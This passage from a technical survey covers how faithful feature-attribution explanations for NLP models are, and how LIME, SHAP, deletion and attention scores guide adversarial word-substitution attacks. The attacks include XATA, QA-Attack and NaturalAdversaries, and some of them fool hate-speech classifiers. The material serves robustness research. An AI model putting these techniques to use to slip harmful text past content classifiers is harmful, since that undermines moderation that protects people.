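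Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence, because ordinary training gives a model no reason to become less certain when a text turns into nonsense. In one example, a paragraph said where two football teams had practiced, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The word "Broncos" had the lowest score, so it was removed first. No reader could then tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence hardly changed. The low score accurately showed that the model hardly relied on "Broncos", and the fault was in the model, which should have relied on it.

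Other cases are harder to interpret because the importance scores change as input reduction removes words. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. The words left at the end are therefore enough to produce the prediction, but they may not be the ones that produced it in the full text.

The researchers also tried to repair the models. They trained them further to maximize

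$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first sum rewards confidence in the correct label $y$ on ordinary texts $x$. In the second, $\tilde{x}$ is a reduced text and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its confidence evenly over the labels. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed about the same, while the average number of words left in paragraph questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", and people's score on reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Training on randomly shortened texts brought no such improvement.

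*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) also shortened prompts for large language models. It removed an average of 65.3% of the characters from prompts that contain worked examples, without changing the content of the output. The figure was 87% for Llama 3.3 70B and 38% for Mistral Small 24B. Such prompts may contain redundant text, so getting the same output from a short remainder does not prove that a model is at fault. Feng and colleagues could argue that their models were at fault because they had tested whether people understood the remainders.

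### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common tests of faithfulness come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Let $R$ be the group of words that an explanation picks out of a text $x$, and let $p$ be the model's confidence in its original label. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R)$$

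$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = p(x) - p(R \text{ alone})$$

Comprehensiveness is the deletion score of a whole group of words, and a high value is good. A low value is good for sufficiency, since it means the model remains confident when its input contains only the chosen words.

In the invented review "Great acting saves dull plot", the model's confidence in "positive" is 0.80. If the effects of the deletions are additive, three possible explanations score as follows.

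| Words picked out | Confidence without them | Comprehensiveness | Confidence with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great, saves | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| great, acting | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| acting, plot | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

"Great" and "saves" do best on both measures. Their sufficiency is negative because the model is more confident without "dull" than with it.

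The two scores in each row sum to 0.36, the total of all five deletion scores. The sum is the same for any group of words if the words' effects are additive, so one score would be enough. The second score adds information only when words interact.

Longer explanations tend to score better on both measures, so DeYoung and colleagues removed or kept the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention weights (numbers inside the model that set how much each word feeds into the next step) and 0.058 for random scores. But attention weights agreed better with the passages people had marked, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280, which shows that an explanation can look more sensible to people and still be less faithful.

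The measures are not very informative when the model is weak. On medical articles, where the model did poorly, comprehensiveness was −0.002 for attention weights and −0.001 for random scores. Such a result could mean that the explanation missed the deciding words or that the model had not learned to rely on any.

Both measures are still used, sometimes in a form that needs only labels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) removes the $k$ highest-ranked parts of a text for several values of $k$ and counts how often the label changes. In the invented review, removing only "great" leaves the label positive, but removing the top two, three or four words turns it negative.

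### Necessary words and sufficient words

Words are necessary for a prediction if the model would not make it without them, and sufficient if they are enough to produce it. The comprehensiveness metric tests for necessity, and the sufficiency metric tests for sufficiency. A single importance score can't represent both properties, because a word can have one without the other. In a review that calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", each word may be sufficient for a positive label without being necessary. In "not bad", the word "not" is necessary for a positive label but hardly sufficient.

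To change the label by changing only one word, an attacker must choose a necessary word. Sufficient words keep the label the same when other words change, and later methods search for groups of them, called anchors or pivot sets.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines both properties as probabilities over a set of altered inputs. For a word $w$ and a label $y$, they are

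$$PS = P(\text{label is } y \mid w \text{ is present}), \qquad PN = P(w \text{ is present} \mid \text{label is } y)$$

Suppose a review has 100 altered versions, and 50 of them contain "great". The model labels 45 of those 50 positive. It also labels 15 of the other 50 positive, for a total of 60. The probability of sufficiency is then 45/50, or 90%, and the probability of necessity is 45/60, or 75%.

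Another way is to alter features selectively. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures necessity by changing one feature and counting how often the output changes. It measures sufficiency by keeping that feature fixed, changing the others, and checking how much harder it is to change the output.

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) used this distinction to explain why some hate-speech classifiers react too strongly, and others too weakly, to mentions of the groups that hate speech targets. If the name of a group is sufficient for the label "hateful", the classifier will flag harmless sentences about that group.

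### The smallest change that flips the label

Deleting a word is a drastic change, and it requires deciding what to put in the word's place. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) uses an adversarial attack instead. If an explanation has found the right features, a small change to them should flip the label, while flipping it by changing only the other features should take a large change.

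Attacks suit this purpose because some of them already use the same quantity as explanations. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that the confidence near an input $x$ is approximately linear:

$$p(x') \approx p(x) + w \cdot (x' - x)$$

Here $w$ is the gradient, which measures how strongly the confidence responds to each part of the input. A gradient-based explanation treats the parts with the largest entries in $w$ as the important ones. A gradient-based attack moves the input in the direction $-w$, which lowers the confidence fastest.

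For a set of features $S$, Hsieh and colleagues define the smallest adversarial change as

$$\epsilon(S) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + \delta) \neq f(x) \ \text{ and } \ \delta = 0 \text{ outside } S$$

where $f$ is the predicted label, $\delta$ is the change and $\|\delta\|$ is its size. They compute it once with $S$ as the important features, where a small result is good, and once with $S$ as all the remaining features, where a large result is good.

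In a simplified version of the invented review, suppose an attacker can move each word along a single dimension. Moving a word by one unit in the harmful direction lowers the confidence by 0.4 for "great", 0.3 for "saves", 0.2 for "acting", 0.2 for "dull" and 0.1 for "plot". The label flips once the confidence has fallen by 0.30. If only "great" and "saves" may move, the smallest change that flips the label has size $0.30/\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.6$. If only the other three may move, it is $0.30/\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2} = 1.0$, so "great" and "saves" pass both tests.

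"Dull" matters in this calculation, even though deleting it makes the review more positive, because an attacker could push it towards a harsher word, a change that deletion does not test.

Finding the exact minimum change is intractable for modern networks. Hsieh and colleagues estimated it with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps along the gradient and stays within set limits. The size of the change it finds is an upper bound on the minimum, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. The attack also needs access to the model's internals. For text, it shifts the word vectors, usually to points that correspond to no real word.

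Researchers can also use the test to choose the features. A greedy search that adds one feature at a time overlooks features that matter only in combination. The researchers' method, Greedy-AS, therefore adds random groups of unchosen features to the set and measures the smallest adversarial change for each combination. It then fits a linear formula to the results and adds the feature with the best coefficient. LIME and SHAP use the same kind of regression, but Greedy-AS weights all groups equally and uses the size of the smallest adversarial change in place of the model's confidence. Before any features are chosen, the coefficients are Banzhaf values, which come from the theory of voting and are related to Shapley values.

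Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on a recurrent network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics. When only the top-ranked words could change, flipping the label took an average change of 2.41 with Greedy-AS, 2.91 with gradients, 3.34 with SHAP, 4.04 with deletion scores and 7.64 with a random ranking. These figures combine results for different numbers of words. When only the remaining words could change, the differences were smaller, with averages of 2.13 for Greedy-AS, 1.74 for deletion scores and 1.71 for a random ranking. Deletion scores helped to find words that flip the label when changed, but keeping those words fixed protected the label hardly better than keeping random words fixed.

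Greedy-AS was built to do well on this test, so its lead there is weak evidence. It also led on insertion and deletion, which track the model's confidence as the top-ranked features are added to a blank input or removed from the full one. But the value used to blank features biases these measures. SHAP and integrated gradients did much better when the test used the same value as the explanation method.

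### Four tests of the same explanations

*On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to BERT and compared it with the deletion-based measures. The paper's sensitivity score is the size of the smallest change to the top-ranked words' vectors that flips the label, so lower is better.

They added a second test, stability, which uses synonym swaps like those in TextFooler. It searches for an altered text on which the model's output stays nearly the same but the ranking of the words changes as much as possible. The score is the rank correlation between the two explanations, with 1 for identical rankings. (Later attacks change explanations in this way on purpose.)

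Yin and colleagues also turned an attack into an explanation method, called VaPGD. It runs projected gradient descent on the whole text and scores each word by how far the attack moved its vector. The table shows results for BERT on short film reviews.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Sensitivity (lower) | Stability (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.412 | 0.853 | −0.343 |
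| Masking one word at a time | 0.498 | 0.208 | 0.655 | 0.604 |
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.208 | 0.626 | 0.458 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.286 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.853 |

LIME scores best on comprehensiveness, and VaPGD scores best on sensitivity and stability. Each does well on tests that change the input the way it does, since LIME removes words and VaPGD shifts their vectors. The plain gradient does almost as well as VaPGD, so most of VaPGD's advantage on sensitivity and stability comes from using gradients rather than from running a full attack.

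LIME's stability dropped to 0.002 on Yelp reviews, so its rankings before and after the synonym swaps were practically unrelated. Some of the drop may be noise, because LIME draws its altered texts at random. Yin and colleagues caution that low stability can also come from the model, which may rely on different words in two similar texts.

The researchers tested the methods on a grammar problem where the right answer is partly known. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", a program that analyzes sentence structure has to decide whether "with" belongs to "saw" or to "cat". The noun "telescope" settles it, and changing it to "tail" reverses the answer. Methods that use only gradients, including VaPGD, tended to rank such nouns at the top. LIME and masking still scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.195 and 0.194 compared with 0.157 for VaPGD. A method that often finds the deciding noun can therefore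 score lower on the standard test.

*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) proposes a test that complements stability. If an attack changes the model's decision but the explanation stays the same, the explanation is suspect. The paper presents passing this test as a necessary condition for faithfulness, so an unfaithful explanation could still pass.

### Are texts with missing words a fair test?

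Like LIME and SHAP, comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on a model's outputs for fragments of the input. The usual objection is that confidence may fall because a fragment is strange rather than because the missing words are important.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, credit this argument to Hooker and colleagues but consider it too weak. They reply that, for a given trained model, the cause of the fall is clear because removing the words changed the output. In their view, asking what the model would have done if fragments had been familiar means asking about a different model.

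Their own objection is that scores based on unfamiliar texts depend on things an explanation should not reflect. Suppose a developer trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves just the mask marker, which never occurred in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on chance, such as the random numbers that training started from. If two training runs both produce a model that is 95% confident that "great" is positive, but the first model is 50% confident that the mask marker is positive and the second 90%, the deletion score of "great" is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, even though both models learned the same thing about the word. People expect a score to reflect what a model learned from data, but here it mostly reflects chance.

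One remedy is to remove words less disruptively. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they replaced words with the mask marker or made the network ignore their positions. Replacing the words' vectors with zeros was up to 10 points worse. Averaging over plausible substitutes from a language model produces the most natural texts, but was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

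A more effective remedy is to train the model on fragments. Counterfactual training pairs each training text with a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and raised accuracy on fragments by up to 22.9 points. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses a similar method with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets.

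Counterfactual training greatly changed the faithfulness scores. Hase and colleagues looked for explanations with high comprehensiveness using random search, which tries random groups of words and keeps the best. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, removing the best groups lowered the confidence of ordinary models by 56 points and that of the retrained models by 32. The researchers concluded that high scores are easier to reach on texts unfamiliar to the model, where more fragments can push its confidence close to 0 or 1.

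But the retrained model's scores don't explain the original model, and someone who can only send queries to a commercial service can't retrain it anyway. The two training methods should also have opposite effects. Feng and colleagues taught models to be uncertain about fragments, which should make removing words look more damaging. Hase and colleagues taught them to give fragments the original label, which should make it look less damaging. How much removing a word changes the model's confidence therefore depends partly on which method the developer chose.

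Hase and colleagues also treated explanation as a search problem, much as attackers do, and limited most methods to 1,000 passes through the model. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A search adapted from HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which characters to change, did worse than random search in almost every comparison, so a technique that works well for attacks doesn't necessarily find good explanations. Only a parallel local search consistently beat random search. It ran ten searches at once, each of which changed the group of words a little at each step and kept only improvements.

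The objection about unfamiliar inputs also applies to attack-based tests. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that the altered inputs may not resemble what the model was trained on. The shifted word vectors in the tests of Hsieh and Yin are a clear example. Swapping real words for other real words stays closer to ordinary language, though an attack may choose odd replacements.

### Explanations built from transferable attacks

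In image classification, researchers have gone further and derived the whole explanation from an attack. Integrated gradients follow a straight line from an arbitrary baseline. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AttEXplore*, follow the path of an attack instead. At each step $t$, the attack changes the image by $\Delta x_t$, and the method multiplies this change by the gradient $g(x_t)$ for each pixel. The attribution is the total over all steps:

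$$A = \int \Delta x_t \odot g(x_t)\, dt$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

The attack is transferable, meaning it is designed to produce images that also fool models other than the one used to make them. Such an attack depends less on the quirks of one model's decision boundary, the border in the space of inputs where the label changes. At each step, AttEXplore imitates a variety of models by making 20 copies of the image, adding noise, randomly altering their frequency components and averaging the gradients.

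On 1,000 images and the network Inception-v3, AttEXplore had an insertion score of 0.473, compared with 0.424 for an earlier attack-based method called AGI and 0.227 for integrated gradients. Its deletion score of 0.030 was better than AGI's 0.044 but worse than those of several older methods. It processed 47 images per second, while AGI processed fewer than one.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried ten other transferable attacks in a follow-up, *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, and improved on AttEXplore by an average of 7.57% across five image models. Both papers evaluate their explanations mainly by inserting and deleting pixels, so the objection to unfamiliar inputs applies to their results too. The method has no direct equivalent for text because words have no frequency components to alter. It also needs gradients, which a query-based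 attacker can't obtain.

### Faithfulness tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still test explanations by removing words, but they take more care in choosing what to compare the results with. *ICE* (2026) compares each explanation with randomly chosen words and removes words in more than one way, including deleting them or replacing them with words from other texts. The choice of method changed the measured faithfulness by up to 44 percentage points. In 18 of 56 English test settings that used deletion, the explanations were "anti-faithful", meaning they did worse than the random baseline. Replacing words avoids broken sentences, but the new words may carry some of the same information, which would make an explanation look less faithful than it is.

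*Compared to What?* (2026) adds a different baseline for language models that answer prompts, which is the effect of harmless rewording. A model may react to any edit, even one that preserves the meaning. A researcher who changes a "he" to a "she" and sees a different answer should therefore first check how often harmless rewording changes the answer by as much. Deletion scores need the same check, since a small fall in confidence may be no larger than the effect of an irrelevant edit.

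For models that generate text, the result also depends on whether the test deletes or inserts words. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), an attribution ranking beat random rankings for 91% of the predicted tokens when the test deleted words, and for 78% when it inserted them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces a method that came second or third in deletion tests and slightly lower in insertion tests, but did better on measures that use the size of the scores as well as their order. A little noise can swap the order of two words with nearly equal scores, and tests that use only the order penalize this.

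There is still no neutral way to remove something from an input. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives an example from medical scans, where masking irrelevant areas pushed a model towards "healthy" even though the tumor was still visible. It corrects the model's outputs for this shift. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) tested three ways of blanking out sound on 1,100 clips. Each made the models favor a different set of labels, even when none of the original sound remained. The paper adds that it is hard to tell whether a correction works, because the tests of faithfulness also depend on what replaces the removed sound.

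Researchers disagree about what to do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. By this standard, deletion scores for most existing models are not valid evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) favors filling the gaps realistically with a generative model, although this adds a second model to check.

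*F-Fidelity* (2024) introduced a way to check the tests themselves. It adds increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation method's scores, so that the correct ranking of the noisy versions from most to least faithful is known in advance. A good test should recover that ranking, and F-Fidelity's own measure did so better than earlier ones on images, time series and text. The experiment shows that the measure can detect added noise, but not how faithful the original explanation was.

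## From 2021: letting LIME and SHAP choose the words to attack

In 2021, attackers began to rank words with LIME or SHAP instead of deletion scores. If an explanation method is better than deletion at finding the words a model relies on, an attack that follows its ranking should flip the label with fewer changes. Several studies report such gains, but in the most direct comparison LIME did slightly worse than deletion.

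Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020) had already used an explanation method to choose words in *Explain2Attack*, but they trained it on another dataset. The later attacks apply explanation methods to the victim model's own answers.

### What LIME and SHAP could add

*Additive Feature Attribution Explainable Methods to Craft Adversarial Attacks for Text Classification* (Chai, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes XATA, an attack that works in two phases, like TextFooler. XATA scores every word with LIME or SHAP, then replaces words according to their scores. Chai and colleagues object to both of the usual ways of scoring because, in their view, gradients often fail to capture a word's direction and deletion scores overlap.

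A word's direction is whether it supports the label or counts against it. In the simplified version of the invented review "Great acting saves dull plot", an attacker can lower the confidence in "positive" by 0.2 by shifting either "acting" or "dull" by one unit, so ranking words by gradient size treats the two alike. But deleting "acting" lowers the confidence by 0.06, while deleting "dull" raises it by 0.11. An attacker who relies on gradient size may therefore waste a change on a word that already counts against the label. LIME and SHAP scores prevent this because they have a sign, but deletion scores also have one, and so do gradients when multiplied by the word's vector, as in input reduction.

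*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) raises a more practical objection to gradients, which is that an attacker can't calculate them for an unknown model. (It counts PWWS among the gradient attacks, although PWWS needs only confidence scores.)

The redundancy problem arises when the effects of words overlap. Suppose a positive review contains "superb", "brilliant" and "catchy", and the model's confidence is 0.90. Removing either "superb" or "brilliant" alone lowers it to 0.86, but removing both lowers it to 0.46. "Catchy" adds 0.08 regardless of the other words.

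| Word | Deletion score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| brilliant | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| catchy | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The Shapley value of "superb" is the average of its effect with "brilliant" present (0.04) and absent (0.40). An attacker who removes words in order of deletion score starts with "catchy" and has to remove all three words before the label flips. With Shapley values, the attacker removes "superb" and "brilliant" first, and the label flips after those two.

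Chai and colleagues tested XATA on classifying reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, and on three regression datasets covering personality, drug reviews and the readability of texts. A regression model predicts a number instead of a label, so an attack tries to push that number away from its original value. XATA did better than gradient-based and deletion-based attacks on both kinds of task.

An earlier version of the study, a 2021 preprint whose abstract appears on ScienceGate's *sensitivity estimation* page, covered only the three review datasets. The victim models were BERT, a convolutional network and two kinds of recurrent network. In the preprint, Chai and colleagues also reported that better explanation methods, such as SHAP, led to more effective attacks. They concluded that researchers who improve explanations also give attackers better tools.

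The gain in accuracy can require many more queries. With 5,000 altered texts, LIME needs 23 times as many queries as deletion to rank the words of an average IMDB review. An attacker with a limited number of queries could rank the words by deletion and use the queries saved to test more replacements.

### LIME against deletion

Before using LIME in LimeAttack, their label-only attack, Zhu and colleagues tested whether it improves a score-based attack. They replaced that attack's deletion ranking with LIME's and attacked three models on short film reviews.

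| Victim model | Accuracy left, deletion | Accuracy left, LIME | Words changed, deletion | Words changed, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1.0% | 1.0% | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| Recurrent network | 0.6% | 0.6% | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| BERT | 8.2% | 8.1% | 16.3% | 17.4% |

The paper labels the accuracy columns "attack success rate", almost certainly by mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, TextFooler succeeds 46.5% to 65.8% of the time against these models on the same dataset, even though it is allowed to change fewer than 10% of the words. In its original test, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in such reviews and cut BERT's accuracy to 11.5%, which is close to the figures in the last row. If these figures are accuracies, both versions of the attack succeeded almost every time.

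LIME's disadvantage is small. The reviews average 18 words, so the difference for BERT is about one extra change in every five reviews. But LIME does worse on all three models, whereas XATA's results suggested it would do better. Zhu and colleagues say this is because deletion already shows each word's influence well when the attacker can see confidence scores.

Shapley values also measure something slightly different from what an attacker needs. If an attack changes three words of an 18-word review, at least 15 words stay as they were. A deletion score measures a word's effect with all 17 others present, while a Shapley value averages the effect over every possible number of other words, from 0 to 17, with equal weight on each. Only a sixth of that weight falls on texts with 15 or more of the other words. The rest falls on fragments that are more damaged than anything the attack produces.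 LIME uses such fragments too, but gives them less weight.

Text length may explain part of the disagreement. Chai and colleagues used datasets that include long reviews, while Zhu and colleagues used single sentences. A long review has more room to repeat its verdict in different words, and LIME and SHAP should have an advantage on such texts. Neither comparison varied length alone, so this is a guess.

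Another possible cause is noise. LimeAttack sends only one altered text per word, so it gets 18 answers for an average review. LIME's formula has 19 unknowns for such a review, one for each word plus the intercept, so the answers alone can't determine the scores. If Zhu and colleagues used the same number of texts in this test, LIME's ranking would have been rough, and more queries might have improved it.

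The two studies also used different explanation methods. Zhu and colleagues compared only LIME with deletion, while the XATA preprint reports that SHAP produced the more effective attacks. However, other comparisons of LIME and SHAP give little reason to expect that SHAP would have changed Zhu and colleagues' result.

### LIME against SHAP

Moreno-Muñoz, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara (2025), in *Subtle Shifts, Significant Threats*, used three explanation tools in the same attack. The third was Captum, a library of several attribution methods that needs access to the model. After a tool picks the important words, a small language model generates one synonym for each. The attack doesn't query the victim model to choose between replacements, so its success depends heavily on which words the tool picks and on whether the synonyms happen to work.

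The researchers attacked BERT and two related models, DistilRoBERTa and XLNet, on film reviews, hate speech and conversations. They rated each attack with a score that combines its success rate with the share of words it changed:

$$\text{ASM} = \text{ASR} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-T}}, \qquad T = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{c_i}{n_i}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, $N$ is the number of texts, $c_i$ is the number of words changed in text $i$ and $n_i$ is its length. Higher scores are better. LIME averaged 0.111, Captum 0.090 and SHAP 0.068.

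This is the opposite of the XATA preprint's finding, but the test put SHAP at a disadvantage. LIME scored whole words, while SHAP scored pieces of words, and the attack replaced only the piece SHAP picked. A synonym for a whole word makes sense more often than a substitute for a fragment, so the difference may be due more to how the attack handled fragments than to SHAP's choices. Captum had a different advantage. It didn't work with XLNet, the model that resisted the attacks best, so its average excludes that model.

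The score also has a weak penalty for changing many words. The published figures fit a base-10 logarithm, with which an attack that changes 10% of the words in every text keeps 73% of its success rate, and one that changes every word keeps 50%.

Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues compared their explanation-based attack with one that replaced two random words in each text. With synonyms from the language model Gemma 2, the explanation-based attack flipped 15.3% of labels on film-review sentences, compared with 4.0% for the random attack. On conversations, the figures were 9.0% and 5.4%. Based on the published scores, however, the explanation-based attack changed about 20% of the words and the random one about 14%. The extra changes could account for much of the difference on conversations, but are unlikely to account for all of it on film reviews. The study shows that explanation methods do better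 than chance, but it didn't compare them with deletion ranking, which takes less computation.

A further test replaced the same important words with random words instead of synonyms. The success rate on film-review sentences rose from 15.3% to 48.9%, while the similarity to the original text dropped from 0.82 to 0.23. Replacing the important words could therefore flip many more labels, but the synonyms were too close in meaning to do it.

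Zhu and colleagues found almost no difference between LIME and SHAP in their label-only attack when queries were scarce. Against a convolutional network, LIME succeeded 49.9% of the time and SHAP 49.7%. With a much larger query budget, SHAP did slightly better, at 61.2% against 59.4%. A decision tree, a simpler method, did as well as SHAP, at 61.6%. The XATA preprint's claim that better explanations make better attacks therefore has some support when queries are plentiful, but the gain is small.

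### SHAP rankings that serve many texts

An attack from 2023 used SHAP to find the important words and then modified them. It did better than TextBugger on four of five datasets and better than TextFooler on three. The researchers used a survey to check whether people would still assign the original labels to the modified texts. They reported that the attack was over 3,100% more effective than TextFooler on texts from Polish Wikipedia.

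Such a large percentage can come from a very small base. *Precise Language Deception* (Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues, 2025) reprints BERT results from what appears to be the same SHAP attack. On test texts from Polish Wikipedia, the attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with synonyms and 10.9% of the time when it deleted letters. If the comparison with TextFooler uses the higher figure, TextFooler flipped only about 0.3% of the labels. It may have done so badly because it was built for English.

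The earlier attack computed SHAP values on a separate part of each dataset and averaged them into one ranking of words. Gniewkowski and colleagues adopted this method, using 100 English news stories and 40 Polish articles. The attacker can then apply the ranking to new texts without explaining each one, which saves queries, but an average doesn't show what a word does in a particular text.

The attack did better on the texts used to rank the words than on new ones. When it deleted letters from important words in Polish articles, it flipped BERT's label for 20% of the texts used for the ranking and 10.9% of new ones. When it replaced important words in English news with synonyms, the figures were 4% and 2.3%. The higher figures represent only eight of 40 Polish articles and four of 100 news stories, so the difference is uncertain. Gniewkowski and colleagues expect the attack to do slightly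 better still with scores computed separately for each text.

Their own contribution is a targeted attack, which tries to make the model give one particular wrong label. They rank each word $w$ by

$$\Delta S(w) = S_A(w) - S_B(w)$$

where $S_A(w)$ is the word's SHAP value for the current label and $S_B(w)$ its value for the label the attacker wants. The best words to change support the first label and count against the second. In one news story about school funding, the word "state" had a value of 0.021 for world news and −0.019 for business, a difference of 0.040. Replacing it with "commonwealth" made GPT-4o-mini classify the story as business news.

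A word that supports both the current label and the target label is a poor choice for a targeted attack, even if its SHAP value for the current label is high. An ordinary deletion score measures only the effect on the current label. But an attacker who sees the confidence for every label can also use deletions to calculate the difference between a word's effects on the two labels, so this comparison doesn't require SHAP.

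### Combining rankings for question answering

In 2025, *Deceiving question-answering models* by Li, Ni and colleagues introduced QA-Attack, which changes words in a passage so that a model gives a wrong answer to a question about it. QA-Attack combines deletion scores with attention weights and uses neither LIME nor SHAP.

QA-Attack averages the attention weights over all the layers of T5, a language model whose training included question answering. A passage word's deletion score is how much the log-probability of the answer falls when that word is removed. QA-Attack converts both sets of scores to a common scale and adds them. (The printed algorithm has a union sign at this step, but the text makes clear that it is a sum.) It then selects the five highest-scoring words and uses BERT to propose two replacements for each.

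Suppose one word scores 0.9 for attention and 0.1 for deletion, while another scores 0.6 for both. Adding the scores ranks the second word higher, with 1.2 against 1.0. The sum favors words that score high with both methods, but a very high score from one method can still outweigh a low score from the other.

Li and colleagues measured the damage with the F1 score, which reflects how much the model's answers overlap with the reference answers and has a maximum of 100. On questions about Wikipedia passages, QA-Attack reduced T5's score from 88.9 to 4.7, while TextFooler reduced it to 10.6. On yes-or-no questions, QA-Attack reduced the score from 85.2 to 8.6, and TextFooler reduced it to 20.1. However, the researchers had adapted TextFooler by leaving out the question, so it ranked the words of a passage without taking into account what the model was asked.

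The comparison between the parts of QA-Attack is more informative. Ranking words by attention and deletion together worked better than using either alone, on both kinds of question and however many words were attacked. Giving more weight to deletion weakened the attack considerably, while giving more weight to attention weakened it only slightly, so attention contributed more. This may be because passages often mention the same fact more than once, so deleting one mention has little effect on the answer.

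It is less clear whether these attacks produced wrong answers. QA-Attack hides each chosen word before BERT proposes replacements, so even the most plausible replacement can have a different meaning. If a passage says that someone was born in Paris and the attack changes "Paris" to "London", a model that answers "London" is correct about the new passage. Li and colleagues note that changing "always" to "sometimes" can reverse the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, but they didn't ask people whether the original answers still fit the altered passages.

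The source of the replacements mattered most for yes-or-no questions. T5's score fell to 8.6 with BERT's suggestions but only to 21.6 with synonyms from WordNet. On the Wikipedia questions, it fell to 4.7 with BERT and 5.3 with WordNet. BERT's suggestions can change the meaning, which may explain part of the attack's success on yes-or-no questions, but it doesn't explain the Wikipedia results as easily.

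Li and colleagues also recorded which kinds of words the attacks chose. "Other" covers words such as pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions.

| Attack and questions | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Adverbs | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Attack, Wikipedia | 34% | 9% | 18% | 3% | 36% |
| TextFooler, Wikipedia | 44% | 13% | 23% | 8% | 12% |
| QA-Attack, yes or no | 10% | 19% | 25% | 18% | 28% |
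| TextFooler, yes or no | 41% | 15% | 27% | 7% | 10% |

For yes-or-no questions, QA-Attack chose fewer nouns and more words that qualify a statement. This makes sense because the answer to "Is the museum always open?" depends on "always", while the answer to a question about who or what is usually a noun. The large share of function words is more surprising, and Li and colleagues suggest that changing them disrupts the sentence's structure. TextFooler skips common function words by design, so its low share of them doesn't show that they are unimportant to the model. QA-Attack's high share may reflect where attention weights tend to fall rather than which words decide the answer.

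### Writing new texts around the important words

The attacks so far keep the original text and replace some of its words. Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022), in *NaturalAdversaries*, kept the important words and wrote a new text around them. They first used LIME or integrated gradients to find the words that most influenced a classifier. They then trained GPT-2, a small text generator, on sequences made up of these words, a label and the full text, so that it learned what kind of text goes with a given set of words and label.

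To attack the classifier, the researchers gave GPT-2 the important words from a text together with the opposite label. For example, given the important words from a hateful message and the label "not hateful", GPT-2 should write a harmless message that contains those words. A classifier that relies on those words alone may still label it hateful. The new text doesn't have to keep the meaning of the old one, so three crowd workers decided its true label.

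Gabriel and colleagues tested the method on hate speech and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They collected 150 texts for each attack and compared the results with TextFooler and a version of HotFlip that changes whole words.

| Attack | Hate speech: natural | Hate speech: fools the model | Inference: natural | Inference: fools the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 53% | 69% | 57% | 57% |
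| HotFlip | 27% | 30% | 64% | 33% |
| NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 67% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| NaturalAdversaries, integrated gradients | 73% | 21% | 89% | 27% |

The crowd workers found the new texts more natural, but in most comparisons these texts fooled the classifiers less than half as often as TextFooler's. LIME, which needs only queries, produced more successful attacks than integrated gradients on both tasks.

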